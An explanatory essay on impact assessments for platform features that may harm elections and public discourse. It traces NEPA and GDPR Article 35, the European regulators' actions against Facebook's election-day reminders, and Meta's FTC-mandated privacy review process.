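# Algorithmic impact assessments for democratic harms: reviewing platform features for their effects on elections, public discourse and privacy

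## What an impact assessment is and how data protection law made it compulsory

An impact assessment is a written review of the harms a decision may cause and of ways to reduce them, carried out before the decision is made. The United States made such reviews compulsory in 1969 for federal projects such as dams and highways. European data protection law later did the same for risky uses of personal data. Since about 2018 researchers and lawmakers have tried to extend the method to software that orders social media feeds, reminds people to vote or answers their questions about candidates.

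Democratic harm is damage to the conduct of elections or to the public discussion citizens rely on, as distinct from damage to one identifiable person. A feed that shows one party's posts more widely than another's could do such damage without wronging any single user in a way they would notice.

Whether a review does any good depends on who has to write it and how early, what it measures, who gets to read it, and whether anyone can stop or change the project if the review finds problems. The American environmental law did well on timing and publicity but provided almost no way to stop bad projects, as the courts eventually made clear.

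### The environmental precedent

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 applies to major federal actions that would significantly affect the environment. Before acting, the responsible agency must write a detailed statement of the likely effects, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. For decades agencies published these statements in draft for comment, and opponents of a project could sue over a poor one. In 1971, in a case over the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that Atomic Energy Commission officials had to consider the statement, not just include it in the file.

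The courts would not tell an agency what to decide. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a planned ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Local groups argued that the Forest Service needed a detailed plan to offset the damage, including harm to a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It said the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, provided it had studied the loss first. In 2025 the Court again described the Act as purely procedural, and told lower courts to give agencies more latitude in deciding the scope of a study.

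The deer example is useful for comparing other laws because it separates three degrees of binding force. A duty to assess requires someone to carry out the review. A duty to act also requires someone to do something about the findings. A power to stop lets someone block the project or feature. The Act imposes only a duty to assess. Courts enforce it, and a judge can hold up a project until the agency has completed an adequate assessment, which may take long enough to end the project. After that, the Act doesn't require the agency to act on the findings or let a judge block the project.

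### From voluntary privacy reviews to the GDPR

Privacy officials in Canada, New Zealand and Australia borrowed the idea in the 1990s and called it privacy impact assessment. An American statute of 2002 required federal agencies to write these assessments for new information systems. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a handbook in 2007 and encouraged organisations to follow it, but no statute required this of private companies, which could skip an assessment if they expected unfavourable findings.

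The European Union, meanwhile, relied on registration. Under its 1995 directive, most organisations had to notify an authority that they were processing personal data. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Its preamble acknowledges that general notification had cost money without always improving protection. The GDPR instead requires organisations to examine risky processing closely, through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

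The "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a social network's feed, the controller is the company that runs the network. "Data subjects" are the people the data describe. The "supervisory authority" is the national data protection regulator.

Article 35 of the GDPR places the duty on the controller and fixes the time: before the processing starts. The trigger is a type of processing that will probably put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk, with new technologies as a particular reason for suspicion. The controller makes that first judgement itself. Three kinds of processing always count:

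- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale processing of sensitive categories of data, or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a public place.

Each national authority must publish a list of further operations that need a DPIA, and may publish a list of operations that do not. One assessment can cover several similar operations with similar risks.

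A platform that infers its users' political leanings from what they read and uses the result to order their feeds probably has to carry out a DPIA, because the GDPR counts political opinions among its sensitive categories of data. Automated evaluation is a weaker ground for requiring one, since the company could argue that the order of posts is not a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on anybody. But an assessor who starts from the sensitivity of the data will think first about leaks, consent and retention periods, and will consider the election late, if at all.

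At a minimum, the assessment must describe the processing and its purposes and weigh whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes. It must also assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects and set out the measures the controller will take against those risks, including safeguards and a way to demonstrate compliance.

Two features of this list matter for political uses. The purposes in the second item are the controller's own, so if the purpose is to keep people reading, the controller assesses whether the ranking is a proportionate way to do that. The article also sets no standard of evidence, so an engineer can rate a risk as low after a large experiment or after a short meeting.

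A controller that has a data protection officer, the in-house adviser on these rules, must seek that officer's advice. The duty to consult people outside the organisation is weaker. The controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate", and without prejudice to commercial interests or security, which gives a company grounds to avoid showing users an unreleased feature. The controller must also check, where necessary, that practice still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. This could be the article's most demanding requirement for a ranking system that engineers adjust every few weeks, though it again relies on the controller to notice the change.

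### When the risk stays high

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before it begins processing if the DPIA shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Authorities apply this duty only when a high risk remains that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, a reading the preamble supports. Read literally, the article would cover almost every DPIA, since a high risk is the reason for writing one.

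The controller then sends the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, and any other information the authority requests. If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, in particular if the controller has not sufficiently identified or reduced the risk, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use any of its powers under Article 58, including a temporary or permanent ban on the processing. A missed deadline does not amount to approval, and the preamble preserves the authority's right to step in afterwards. For tasks in the public interest, national law may also require authorisation in advance.

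The GDPR therefore has all three degrees of binding force, at least on paper, but the link between the first and the third is weak. The authority hears about a feature under Article 36 only if the controller concludes that its own remedies have failed, and few product teams are eager to admit that. A controller that records the remaining risk as moderate sends the authority nothing. The authority can still ban a feature without a consultation, for example after learning of it from a newspaper, but by then the feature may be days from launch or already running.

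Skipping a required DPIA carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Defying an authority's order doubles both limits. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a practising lawyer's guide, treats a deficient assessment, like a missing one, as an infringement. Fines for this offence alone can be small. In 2020 the Finnish authority fined a water company €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without a DPIA.

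Article 35 does not require the controller to publish the result. The authority can demand to see it, but the article gives users, journalists, rival parties and election officials no such right. This is the biggest difference from the environmental model, in which outsiders read the study and sued the agency over its gaps.

### A court rejects a poor assessment

Outsiders do sometimes get that far. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The force mounted cameras on vans, scanned the faces of passers-by, compared them with a watchlist and deleted the data of people who did not match. The High Court found for the police in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that result on three of five grounds, and one of the three was the force's DPIA. (Police processing falls under a separate provision, section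 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, but its content is close to that of Article 35.)

The court first decided that the rules on facial recognition left too much to individual officers, who could choose both whom to put on the watchlist and where to park the van. The use of the cameras therefore breached the right to private life. The force had written its DPIA on the assumption that there was no breach, so the court held that the document had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to address the defects the court had found.

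*Bridges* shows that judges will examine the content of a DPIA as well as check that one exists. It is less helpful as a precedent for democratic harm. The Information Commissioner, who intervened in the case, also complained that the DPIA ignored the risk to freedom of expression and assembly. This was the closest the litigation came to a political effect, but the court did not base its decision on it. Bridges himself could sue because the police had very probably scanned his face. He won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, but no order to switch the cameras off.

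### The Digital Omnibus

The rules on DPIAs are now under revision. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, would draw up EU-wide lists of operations that do and do not need an assessment, plus a common template and method. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a summary of its joint opinion with the EU's own data protection supervisor, calls the common lists and templates positive.

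The dispute is over who makes the final decision. In the Commission's version, the EDPB would only propose the lists, the template and the method, and the Commission could revise them before giving them legal force. A draft compromise among member states, dated 22 June and included in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would have the EDPB establish and publish them itself. The Commission would only adopt the template as the EDPB had written it. Both versions set a deadline of nine months after the regulation begins to apply and require a review at least every three years.

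Who writes these lists matters because nobody has to assess the operations on the exempt list, and the Commission is a political body with an industrial policy, while the authorities are independent by law. The lists could also strengthen the rules. If the EDPB named the ranking of political content by inferred opinion as an operation that always needs a DPIA, every platform in the EU that does this would have to carry one out, with no further argument over whether the requirement applies.

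The June draft does not change the trigger for an assessment, its four required contents or Article 36. More would depend on the phrase "high risk", though, because controllers would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to result in a high risk to people. They would have 96 hours to report it.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks among the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. That may take a while, as Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) had described the camps in Parliament as still far apart two weeks earlier. Over the summer, *The digital omnibus is going on summer break your rights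 are not*, by the digital rights network EDRi, noted that the lead committees' draft report did not yet cover every issue. The 2016 wording applies until a final text takes effect.

### What "algorithmic impact assessment" added

An algorithmic impact assessment is an impact assessment of an automated system, such as a decision tool or a feed ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, did much to popularize the phrase. It focused on public agencies and tools such as software that scores defendants or allocates benefits. Under its proposal, an agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and disclose the systems it had or planned to buy. It would assess their effects on fairness and bias across affected communities, let outside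 researchers examine those effects over time, and take public comments before buying anything. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

The scheme proposed by Reisman and colleagues examined a system and its effects on groups of people, whereas a DPIA examines the data. It was also meant to be read by the public. It followed the environmental model rather than the GDPR, with published drafts that anyone could comment on. But the scheme had no statute behind it and covered government purchases, so it would not have applied to a company changing its own feed.

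Later schemes adopted different parts of the data protection impact assessment. Canada's federal government built a scored questionnaire for its own departments, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections every year.

*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) explains why the audience for an assessment matters so much. It starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain its conduct, and a forum, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For algorithms, the actor is the developer and the forum is the regulator. Metcalf and colleagues think two parties are too few, because the developer writes the documents and chooses which effects they cover, and a regulator that deals only with developers tends to drift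 towards their idea of the problem. They would add the public as a third party, with access to the documents and standing to challenge in court what the regulator did with them, which is roughly how environmental assessments have worked.

They also point out that a company may be liable for dangers it knew of and ignored, which gives it an incentive not to look for them. Any duty to assess has to overcome that incentive, and an assessment that covers only what the controller chooses to examine does not.

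### Why elections fit the tool badly

Suppose a platform's reminder to vote happens to reach one party's supporters more reliably than the other's, and raises turnout among that party's four million supporters by 0.3 percentage points. The 12,000 extra votes could decide a close race. But an honest assessor who checked each user for a high risk to their rights and freedoms could find none, because each recipient got a truthful reminder to do something most people approve of.

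The GDPR protects natural persons with regard to the processing of their personal data (Article 1, reprinted in *GDPR recitals and articles*, 2017), so the risk section of a DPIA concerns data subjects. A citizen with no account on the platform may have no data in the system, but still lives under the same elected government as its users. Article 35 does mention "other persons concerned", though only among the interests to consider when choosing safeguards.

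Legal remedies follow the same pattern. Metcalf and colleagues use facial recognition as their example. The harm originates in data about whole populations, but courts, especially in the United States, hear complaints from one injured person at a time. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over their use of the technology because they had wrongly arrested him, but nobody could sue over the skewed training data itself. Voters could not bring even a case like Williams's over a skewed election, since none of them can show that the feed changed the result for them in particular.

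The phrase "rights and freedoms" is broad enough to cover free expression and the right to vote as well as privacy. An authority could read it that way and use its power to ban on that basis. But a wider reading changes only which harms the assessor may consider. To detect the 12,000 votes, somebody has to compare large numbers of people who got the reminder with similar people who did not, and Article 35 does not require any controller to make that comparison.

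## Facebook's election reminders, halted by data protection authorities

Facebook has made that comparison at least twice, both times in the United States and with political scientists who published the results. They studied a box at the top of the feed on election day that reminded adults to vote, linked to a page for finding a polling place and offered an "I Voted" button, which users could click to tell their friends they had voted. Facebook later brought versions of the reminder to Europe, where data protection authorities in Ireland, Italy and Spain objected.

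### What the box did to turnout

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million of them, chosen at random, saw the box with pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. Another 611,000 saw the box without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no box.

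Pressing the button is weak evidence that someone voted, because people like to be seen as voters. So the researchers matched 6.3 million users to the public voting records of 13 states. People who saw the box with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw no box. People who saw the box without the faces voted at the same rate as those who saw no box.

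An effect of 0.39 points on the matched users comes to roughly 24,000 voters. The 13 states have about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national figure is about 60,000. This estimate is cautious in that it assumes no effect on users whom the researchers could not match because of nicknames or typing errors. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the direct effect could plausibly have been anywhere from under 10,000 votes to about 110,000.

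Most of the extra votes came from friends of the people who saw the message. Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and called the top fifth "close". A user's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who had received the version with faces. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on turnout. Summed over all close friendships, the effect came to another 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

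The effect narrowly held up two years later. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already urging everybody to vote. They estimated a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44, and 270,000 extra votes once they included close friends. The raw difference between the groups was 0.17 points, which could have been chance, and the result became significant only when they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. The estimate was imprecise partly because Facebook withheld the messages entirely from only 1% of users, wanting most to have the same election day experience.

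### Who gets the reminder

An extra 340,000 votes spread evenly over a country would rarely change a result, but Bond and colleagues pointed out that George W. Bush won Florida, and the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a reminder raises each person's chance of voting by 0.39 percentage points, it would give one candidate a net gain of 537 votes by reaching about 138,000 more of that candidate's supporters than of the other's.

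In a 2014 New Republic essay, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagined Facebook's founder deliberately using election reminders to favor one side. The company can predict users' party from their "likes", so it could leave the reminder out of the feeds of people who support the other side. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering. The people who got no reminder would have the most reason to complain, but they might never learn that there had been one.

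Nobody has shown that Facebook deliberately used its reminders to favour a party, but a reminder can do so unintentionally. One that reaches only people who log in on election day helps whichever party those people support. Neither Bond and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues reported which party the extra voters favoured.

Zittrain thought a law against digital gerrymandering would be a mistake, at least in the United States, where the First Amendment protects a company's choices about what to display. He preferred a voluntary status that would give tax breaks or legal immunities to companies that promised not to personalise content for their own ideological ends. European authorities could use an existing law, but it dealt with personal data.

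### Ireland, February 2020

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first to raise concerns. During the European Parliament elections of May 2019, Facebook showed Italians a message headed "Time to vote!" that invited them to share that they had voted. The Garante passed its doubts to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which is Facebook's lead authority for cross-border cases under the GDPR because the company has its main EU establishment in Dublin.

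Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took up Facebook's election reminder shortly before the Irish general election of 8 February 2020. According to its *DPC statement on Facebook Election Day Reminder* (2020), its main concern was transparency. It doubted that users could tell what data Facebook collected when they interacted with the reminder or how the company then used it. The Irish Times' *Facebook forced by DPC to suspend use of election day voting tool* reported a more specific worry, that the data might be used for targeted advertising, though the DPC did not say that this had happened.

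The DPC asked for several changes, which it did not list publicly. Facebook could not make them before polling day, so it dropped the reminder for the Irish election. It also confirmed that it would not run the feature at any EU election until it had answered the DPC's concerns. A spokeswoman called the reminder "a positive feature" and said the company had paused it over whether users got enough information.

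"Forced" in the newspaper's headline is a little strong, since the DPC described the decision as Facebook's own and announced no formal order. An election reminder is useless once the election is over, so a regulator can stop one without using any legal power by raising a serious question a few weeks beforehand. Because the DPC was the lead authority, voters in every member state lost the feature as a result of a conversation in Dublin.

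### A dating service and a chatbot

In the same month as the Irish election, Facebook was about to launch a dating service in the EU. Unlike an election reminder, the service was not tied to a fixed date, so it could be postponed. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020), Facebook first contacted the DPC on 3 February about a launch planned for 13 February, and it supplied neither the DPIA nor any record of how it had reached its decisions. On 10 February DPC officers went to the company's Dublin offices and collected documents. The following night Facebook told them it had postponed the launch. The service opened in Europe that October.

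Google ran into the same objection in June 2023 with its chatbot Bard. Silicon Republic quoted the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, as saying that Google had only recently announced it would launch Bard that week and that his office had not seen a detailed briefing or a DPIA. Google delayed the launch. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), dated 13 July, reports that the company had since given users more information and control over their data and was going ahead with the rollout. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google was required to carry out a DPIA, and had done so, before it used Europeans' personal data to develop its language model PaLM 2.

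In both cases a missing document was enough to delay the launch, even though the GDPR requires a company to send its DPIA to the regulator only if a high risk remains. The DPC has to learn of a launch in time to act, and it got ten days' notice for the dating service and about a week for Bard.

### Italy, from 2022 to 2024

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, brought the reminder back to the EU in 2021 under the name Election Day Information. For Italy's parliamentary election on 25 September 2022, Meta (2022) announced that Facebook would show users aged 18 and over reminders linking to the Interior Ministry's website. Instagram users got three election stickers that linked to the same site. Meta described both measures as a collaboration with the ministry.

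The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 21 dicembre 2022* (2022) records what followed. On 21 September the Garante asked Meta about the legal basis for the feature, how long it would keep the data and what it had agreed with the ministry. Meta's reply did not address most of these questions. On 23 September the Garante asked Meta to suspend the feature, and Meta refused late that evening. The reminders were still running when Italians voted two days later. The Hindu reported Meta's public response that it had designed its Italian election tools to respect privacy.

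Meta also argued that the DPC had already reviewed Election Day Information before the 2021 launch, but that review was much narrower than Meta implied. In March 2021 the DPC told other authorities that it had looked only at transparency when a user interacts with the feature, and that Facebook was still responsible for complying with the GDPR. According to the Garante, the DPC's recommendations amounted to putting the privacy policy link in a better place and making clear that the feature had no advertising purpose. The Garante asked the DPC to consider a temporary halt before the vote. The DPC pressed Meta for fuller answers but took no corrective measure.

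Meta's second letter had said that it would aggregate the data within 90 days and might share the results with researchers, government partners and "electoral committees". The Garante calculated that the 90 days, counted from the vote, would end on 23 December. On 21 December it used Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets an authority bypass the lead authority in exceptional circumstances and take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. It formally warned Meta that the processing probably broke the law.

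Its objections in that decision were all about data:

- Meta had named no clear legal basis, and a commercial company could not simply adopt a public purpose of its own choosing.
- A reminder might need a user's age and nationality, but not gender, location, type of device or a record of clicks.
- Meta had given two inconsistent accounts of how long it would keep the data.
- The data could reveal political opinions, one of the GDPR's sensitive categories.

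The last of these rests on an argument about Italy. The constitution calls voting a civic duty, but since 1993 the state has not punished people who stay at home, and Italians often treat abstention as a protest against the parties. Whether somebody looked up how to vote can therefore hint at that person's politics. The inference is weak when based on a single click on a link, but less so when the company also knows the person's age, sex and town, and is considering sharing statistics with electoral committees.

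The case took another eighteen months, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025). The DPC accepted that the matter substantially affected only Italians, which gave the Garante authority to decide it. In March 2023 the Garante provisionally restricted the processing. On 20 June 2024 it banned Meta from processing Italian users' data collected through the feature and fined the company €25 million. It also reprimanded Meta for poor cooperation and warned it against using the feature at another Italian election without a proper legal basis.

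Meta argued that it had offered a civic service. The Garante answered that a civic purpose would need a law giving the company a task in the public interest, and that no Italian law did so. It added that Italy tightly controls election information around polling day to protect voters from undue pressure, and that even broadcasters need authorisation before they explain how to vote. On this reasoning, even a perfectly fair reminder would have been unlawful.

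### Spain's three-month order

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, acted before the vote. *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (AEPD, 2024) announced on 31 May 2024 that Meta must suspend two features in Spain, Election Day Information and the Voter Information Unit. Both gave Facebook and Instagram users information about the European Parliament elections, in which Spain voted on 9 June.

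The legal basis was again the urgency procedure of Article 66. According to the AEPD, Meta planned to process data including names, IP addresses, age, gender and records of how people used the features. The AEPD found that the plan would break at least the GDPR principles of lawfulness, data minimisation (collecting only what the purpose requires) and storage limitation (keeping data only as long as necessary). It also feared that Meta would build more detailed profiles of users and pass data to third parties who would use it for unstated purposes.

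A 2019 circular from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), which forbids using big data or AI to infer people's ideology from other personal data, looks more like background to the order than a legal basis for it. *The Spanish Data Protection Agency suspends the launch of Meta's Election Day* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2024) treats the circular as a second basis. However, the AEPD's own announcement mentions it only at the end, under a separate heading, and the circular was written for political parties.

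Lexology Pro's *Spain blocks Meta election tools* (2024) reported that Meta disagreed with the AEPD but complied. Its spokesperson said the company had designed the tools to respect users' privacy and comply with the GDPR, much as it had said in Italy two years earlier. A source at the company added that the tools recorded nothing about whom users voted for. The AEPD could have asked the EDPB for an urgent opinion or decision to make the measure final, but it had not done so. The order could therefore lapse after three months, well after the election, without a final ruling on whether the feature was lawful.

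Meta had planned to launch the features in every EU country except Italy, where the Garante's case was still open. Once Spain was also excluded, voters in 25 countries were due to get a reminder for the European Parliament election and voters in two were not. The damage from this unevenness is limited because each country has a fixed number of seats, which low turnout can't reduce. Low turnout in Spain could still affect which Spanish parties win those seats.

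### What the authorities left unmeasured

None of the three authorities reported an estimate of how many people the reminder would bring to the polls, or checked whether it reached some groups of voters more than others. The Garante came closest, writing that action concerning the right to vote can have a decisive effect on a country's political life. It also sent its final decision to the Interior Ministry and the communications regulator so they could check the feature against electoral law. But it asked Meta about retention periods and legal bases, not how many reminders were sent by region or age group.

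None of the three authorities publicly cited a missing or inadequate DPIA as a reason for objecting to the election reminders, although the DPC held up a dating service and a chatbot because it hadn't seen a DPIA for either. The December 2022 decision in Italy doesn't cite Article 35 at all.

Part of the explanation is that these offices enforce the GDPR and have no mandate over turnout. Their demands also conflicted with what a test of fairness would need. Checking whether a reminder reaches voters evenly requires the age, sex and location of the people who saw it, and measuring whether it makes them vote requires records of who saw it and a holdback group of randomly chosen users who did not. The Garante objected to most of this as excessive. It also objected to sharing results with researchers, which is how the public learned about the American experiments.

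Meta could reduce the conflict by counting reminders by region and age band, deleting the individual records within days and publishing the totals. A regulator could accept checking for even reach as a legitimate purpose if Meta declared it beforehand. The totals would show whether a reminder had missed young or rural users. Measuring whether users voted would require matching them to electoral registers, as the American researchers did, which is far more intrusive than anything the Garante complained about.

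### The votes a halt may cost

If the reminders raise turnout, halting them means fewer people vote. Bond and colleagues' total is equivalent to between five and six extra votes for every thousand users who saw the box with their friends' faces. At that rate, in a country with 20 million adult users, more than 100,000 fewer people would vote because a regulator objected to a privacy notice. Facebook called its reminder a positive feature for this reason, and a regulator who weighs only the risk to data ignores the lost votes.

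This argument is strongest against the Irish pause of 2020. That feature had an "I voted" button and invited people to tell their friends, much like the version that worked in 2010. The argument is much weaker against the Italian and Spanish decisions. Meta and the authorities described Election Day Information as a reminder with a link to an official website, which resembles the version without faces that had no measurable effect in 2010. However, the group that saw that version was small enough that the experiment could have missed an effect of half a percentage point. Both experiments were American, and nobody has published a comparable one for a European election. The Instagram stickers, which users passed on to their followers, may have worked better than the Facebook box.

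The Garante's reasoning also gives grounds to doubt that the lost votes are a harm. If abstaining is a political choice, a private company that persuades people to vote is taking part in the election. Many people would reply that a reminder leaves that choice unchanged and only helps those who forgot to vote.

The argument that halting the reminder lost votes assumes that the reminder was neutral between parties, and no authority asked Meta for the figures that would show whether it was. If the people it brought to the polls leaned towards one party, running the reminder helped that party and stopping it helped the others.

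## Meta's privacy review and its power over product launches

The European authorities that objected to Facebook's election reminders were outside the company and acted when a vote was days away or already over. Meta also has its own reviewers, who until recently could hold back a feature before any regulator had heard of it. They gained that power through an order that followed an election scandal but does not mention elections.

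### From Cambridge Analytica to a 5 billion dollar penalty

In 2014, about 270,000 people took a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built as a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let apps read data about their users' friends, so the quiz collected data from roughly 87 million profiles. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, which built psychological profiles of voters and used them to target advertising. Its clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A former employee revealed this to the press in March 2018. Nobody has shown that the profiles changed any votes.

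The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It has no authority over how campaigns persuade voters, but it already had a consent order against Facebook. *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012) settled charges about apps' and advertisers' access to users' data. Facebook promised not to misrepresent how private that data was and to get users' express consent before sharing it more widely than their settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme and pay for outside assessments of it. The order carried no fine, but it made one possible later, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception and can seek heavy penalties for breaking an order.

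The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had violated its 2012 privacy order. Four months after the order became final, the company removed a warning on its main privacy page that friends' apps could receive a user's information, but kept sharing the information. In 2014 it announced that it would stop sharing friends' data, but some developers were still receiving it in June 2018. The agency also alleged that when developers broke Facebook's rules, the company often decided whether to punish them based on whether it made money from them.

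Facebook had a privacy programme and outside assessments throughout. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that Facebook's controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, during which the company learned about Cambridge Analytica's data.

Facebook settled in July 2019 without admitting the allegations. It paid $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, but only a little more than a month of its 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, as long as it documented its decisions.

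### The order in force since 2020

A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the new order took effect that month. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Facebook must carry out a privacy review before it introduces "each new or modified product, service, or practice". This requirement is broader than the European rule, which calls for a DPIA only if a company thinks the risk is probably high.

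An outside assessor examines the privacy programme, including the reviews, for its first 180 days and then every two years. Facebook picks the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice, and the assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say. A board committee of independent directors meets the assessor every quarter, partly without managers in the room. Facebook can remove its chief privacy officer for product only if a majority of that committee agrees. Shareholders need two thirds of the votes to remove a committee member for privacy decisions taken in good faith. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cannot remove a member for such decisions alone, because he controls more than half of the votes but less than two thirds.

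Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC, every quarter and every year, that the company is complying. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties. But the order lets Zuckerberg rely on his subordinates' certifications and on summaries of the reviews, so a mistake deep in the company would probably not expose him to penalties. A serious risk that appears in one of those summaries might, and this gives reviewers leverage over product teams.

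The order lasts until at least April 2040, and a new government complaint alleging a breach would restart the 20 years.

The effect on the company was large, at least in staffing and spending. Meta reported that the number of employees working mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023. Meta (2025) put its spending on the programme at over $8 billion since 2019, more than the fine. According to Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), each month its staff reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features before release.

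### One change goes through review

Suppose that in 2022 some engineers want to rank posts in the feed partly by how long each user pauses on them. The app already records pauses, say to check that pictures load properly, and the engineers want to use these records to guess what each person would like to see next.

A Meta product manager takes a product idea to the privacy review team. According to Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, a programme manager runs the review, brings in colleagues from legal, public policy, product marketing and security, and steers everyone towards measures they can all accept.

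The group then has to decide whether the change presents a "material risk" to users' information. The order's examples include completely new products, features for minors and material changes in how the company uses data. Using loading records to predict people's interests looks like a material change, so the company must write a Privacy Review Statement. It describes the data, the notice to users, the risks and the safeguards. The statement must also list any other safeguards the company knew of and rejected, with a reason for each.

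That last requirement is the most awkward for a product team. Reviewers might want to delete the pause records after 30 days, while the engineers want to keep them for a year to make the ranking more accurate. If they compromise on 90 days, the statement has to record the 30-day option and explain why the company rejected it, and an FTC lawyer could read that explanation years later.

The review ends in approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. In this example, the reviewers approve the feature on condition that the engineers delete the records after 90 days and exclude users under 18. The feature goes live once the engineers have made these changes. The statement goes into a quarterly report for Zuckerberg and the assessor, who must receive the full set of statements at least 21 days before the board committee meets. The FTC can request a copy, but users see at most a notice.

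The order does not explicitly bar Facebook from releasing a feature that its reviewers rejected. It requires a record of the "decision or recommendation", and a manager can overrule a recommendation. A company that released a feature over its reviewers' objections would have trouble convincing the assessor that its safeguards controlled the risk, but the reviewers' veto was Facebook's own practice. In the terms of the environmental cases, the order imposes a strict duty to assess and a fairly firm duty to act, but leaves the power to stop a launch with the company.

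Reviewers sometimes used their power to delay launches. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) reported that a review had delayed a grant programme for small businesses in Europe during the pandemic until the company settled how to limit its use of the data. Facebook chose to publicise this example, so it is a poor guide to how often reviewers prevailed in disputes over profitable products.

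Nobody in the imaginary meeting had to ask whether people pause longest on posts that make them angry about politics, or whether the feed would then show them more such posts, because the order defines the risk as unauthorised access, collection, use, destruction or disclosure of information. Unlike the GDPR, the order does not name political opinions among its examples of sensitive data. Meta brought its election reminders back to Europe in 2021, so the feature that the Italian authority later banned presumably passed a review of this kind.

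### Integrity reviews

Meta's staff asked some of the missing questions in a parallel process, the integrity review. At Meta, "integrity" covers misinformation, violent content and similar abuse, whereas in the FTC's order it means that nobody has corrupted or falsified the data. An integrity reviewer would consider whether a new way of sharing posts could help false stories spread. This review was the closest Meta came to assessing democratic harm before a launch.

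No FTC order covered Meta's integrity reviews, so the company did not have to hire an outside assessor for them, certify them or record the safeguards it rejected. It could also reorganise the staff without a vote by its directors. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on election risks, and moved the members to other teams.

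The integrity reviewers still had some weight because their work was part of the same approval system. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reports that updates could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors had approved them. A privacy order therefore probably lent some force to misinformation reviews that it did not require. Sharing a system also meant that anything that weakened it for privacy would weaken it for integrity reviews, which had no legal backing of their own.

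### Automation in 2025

The weakening began early that year. TheFly, citing The Information, reported that under a company memo, Meta's privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches, and the company would revisit earlier decisions because some practices had become "risk-averse".

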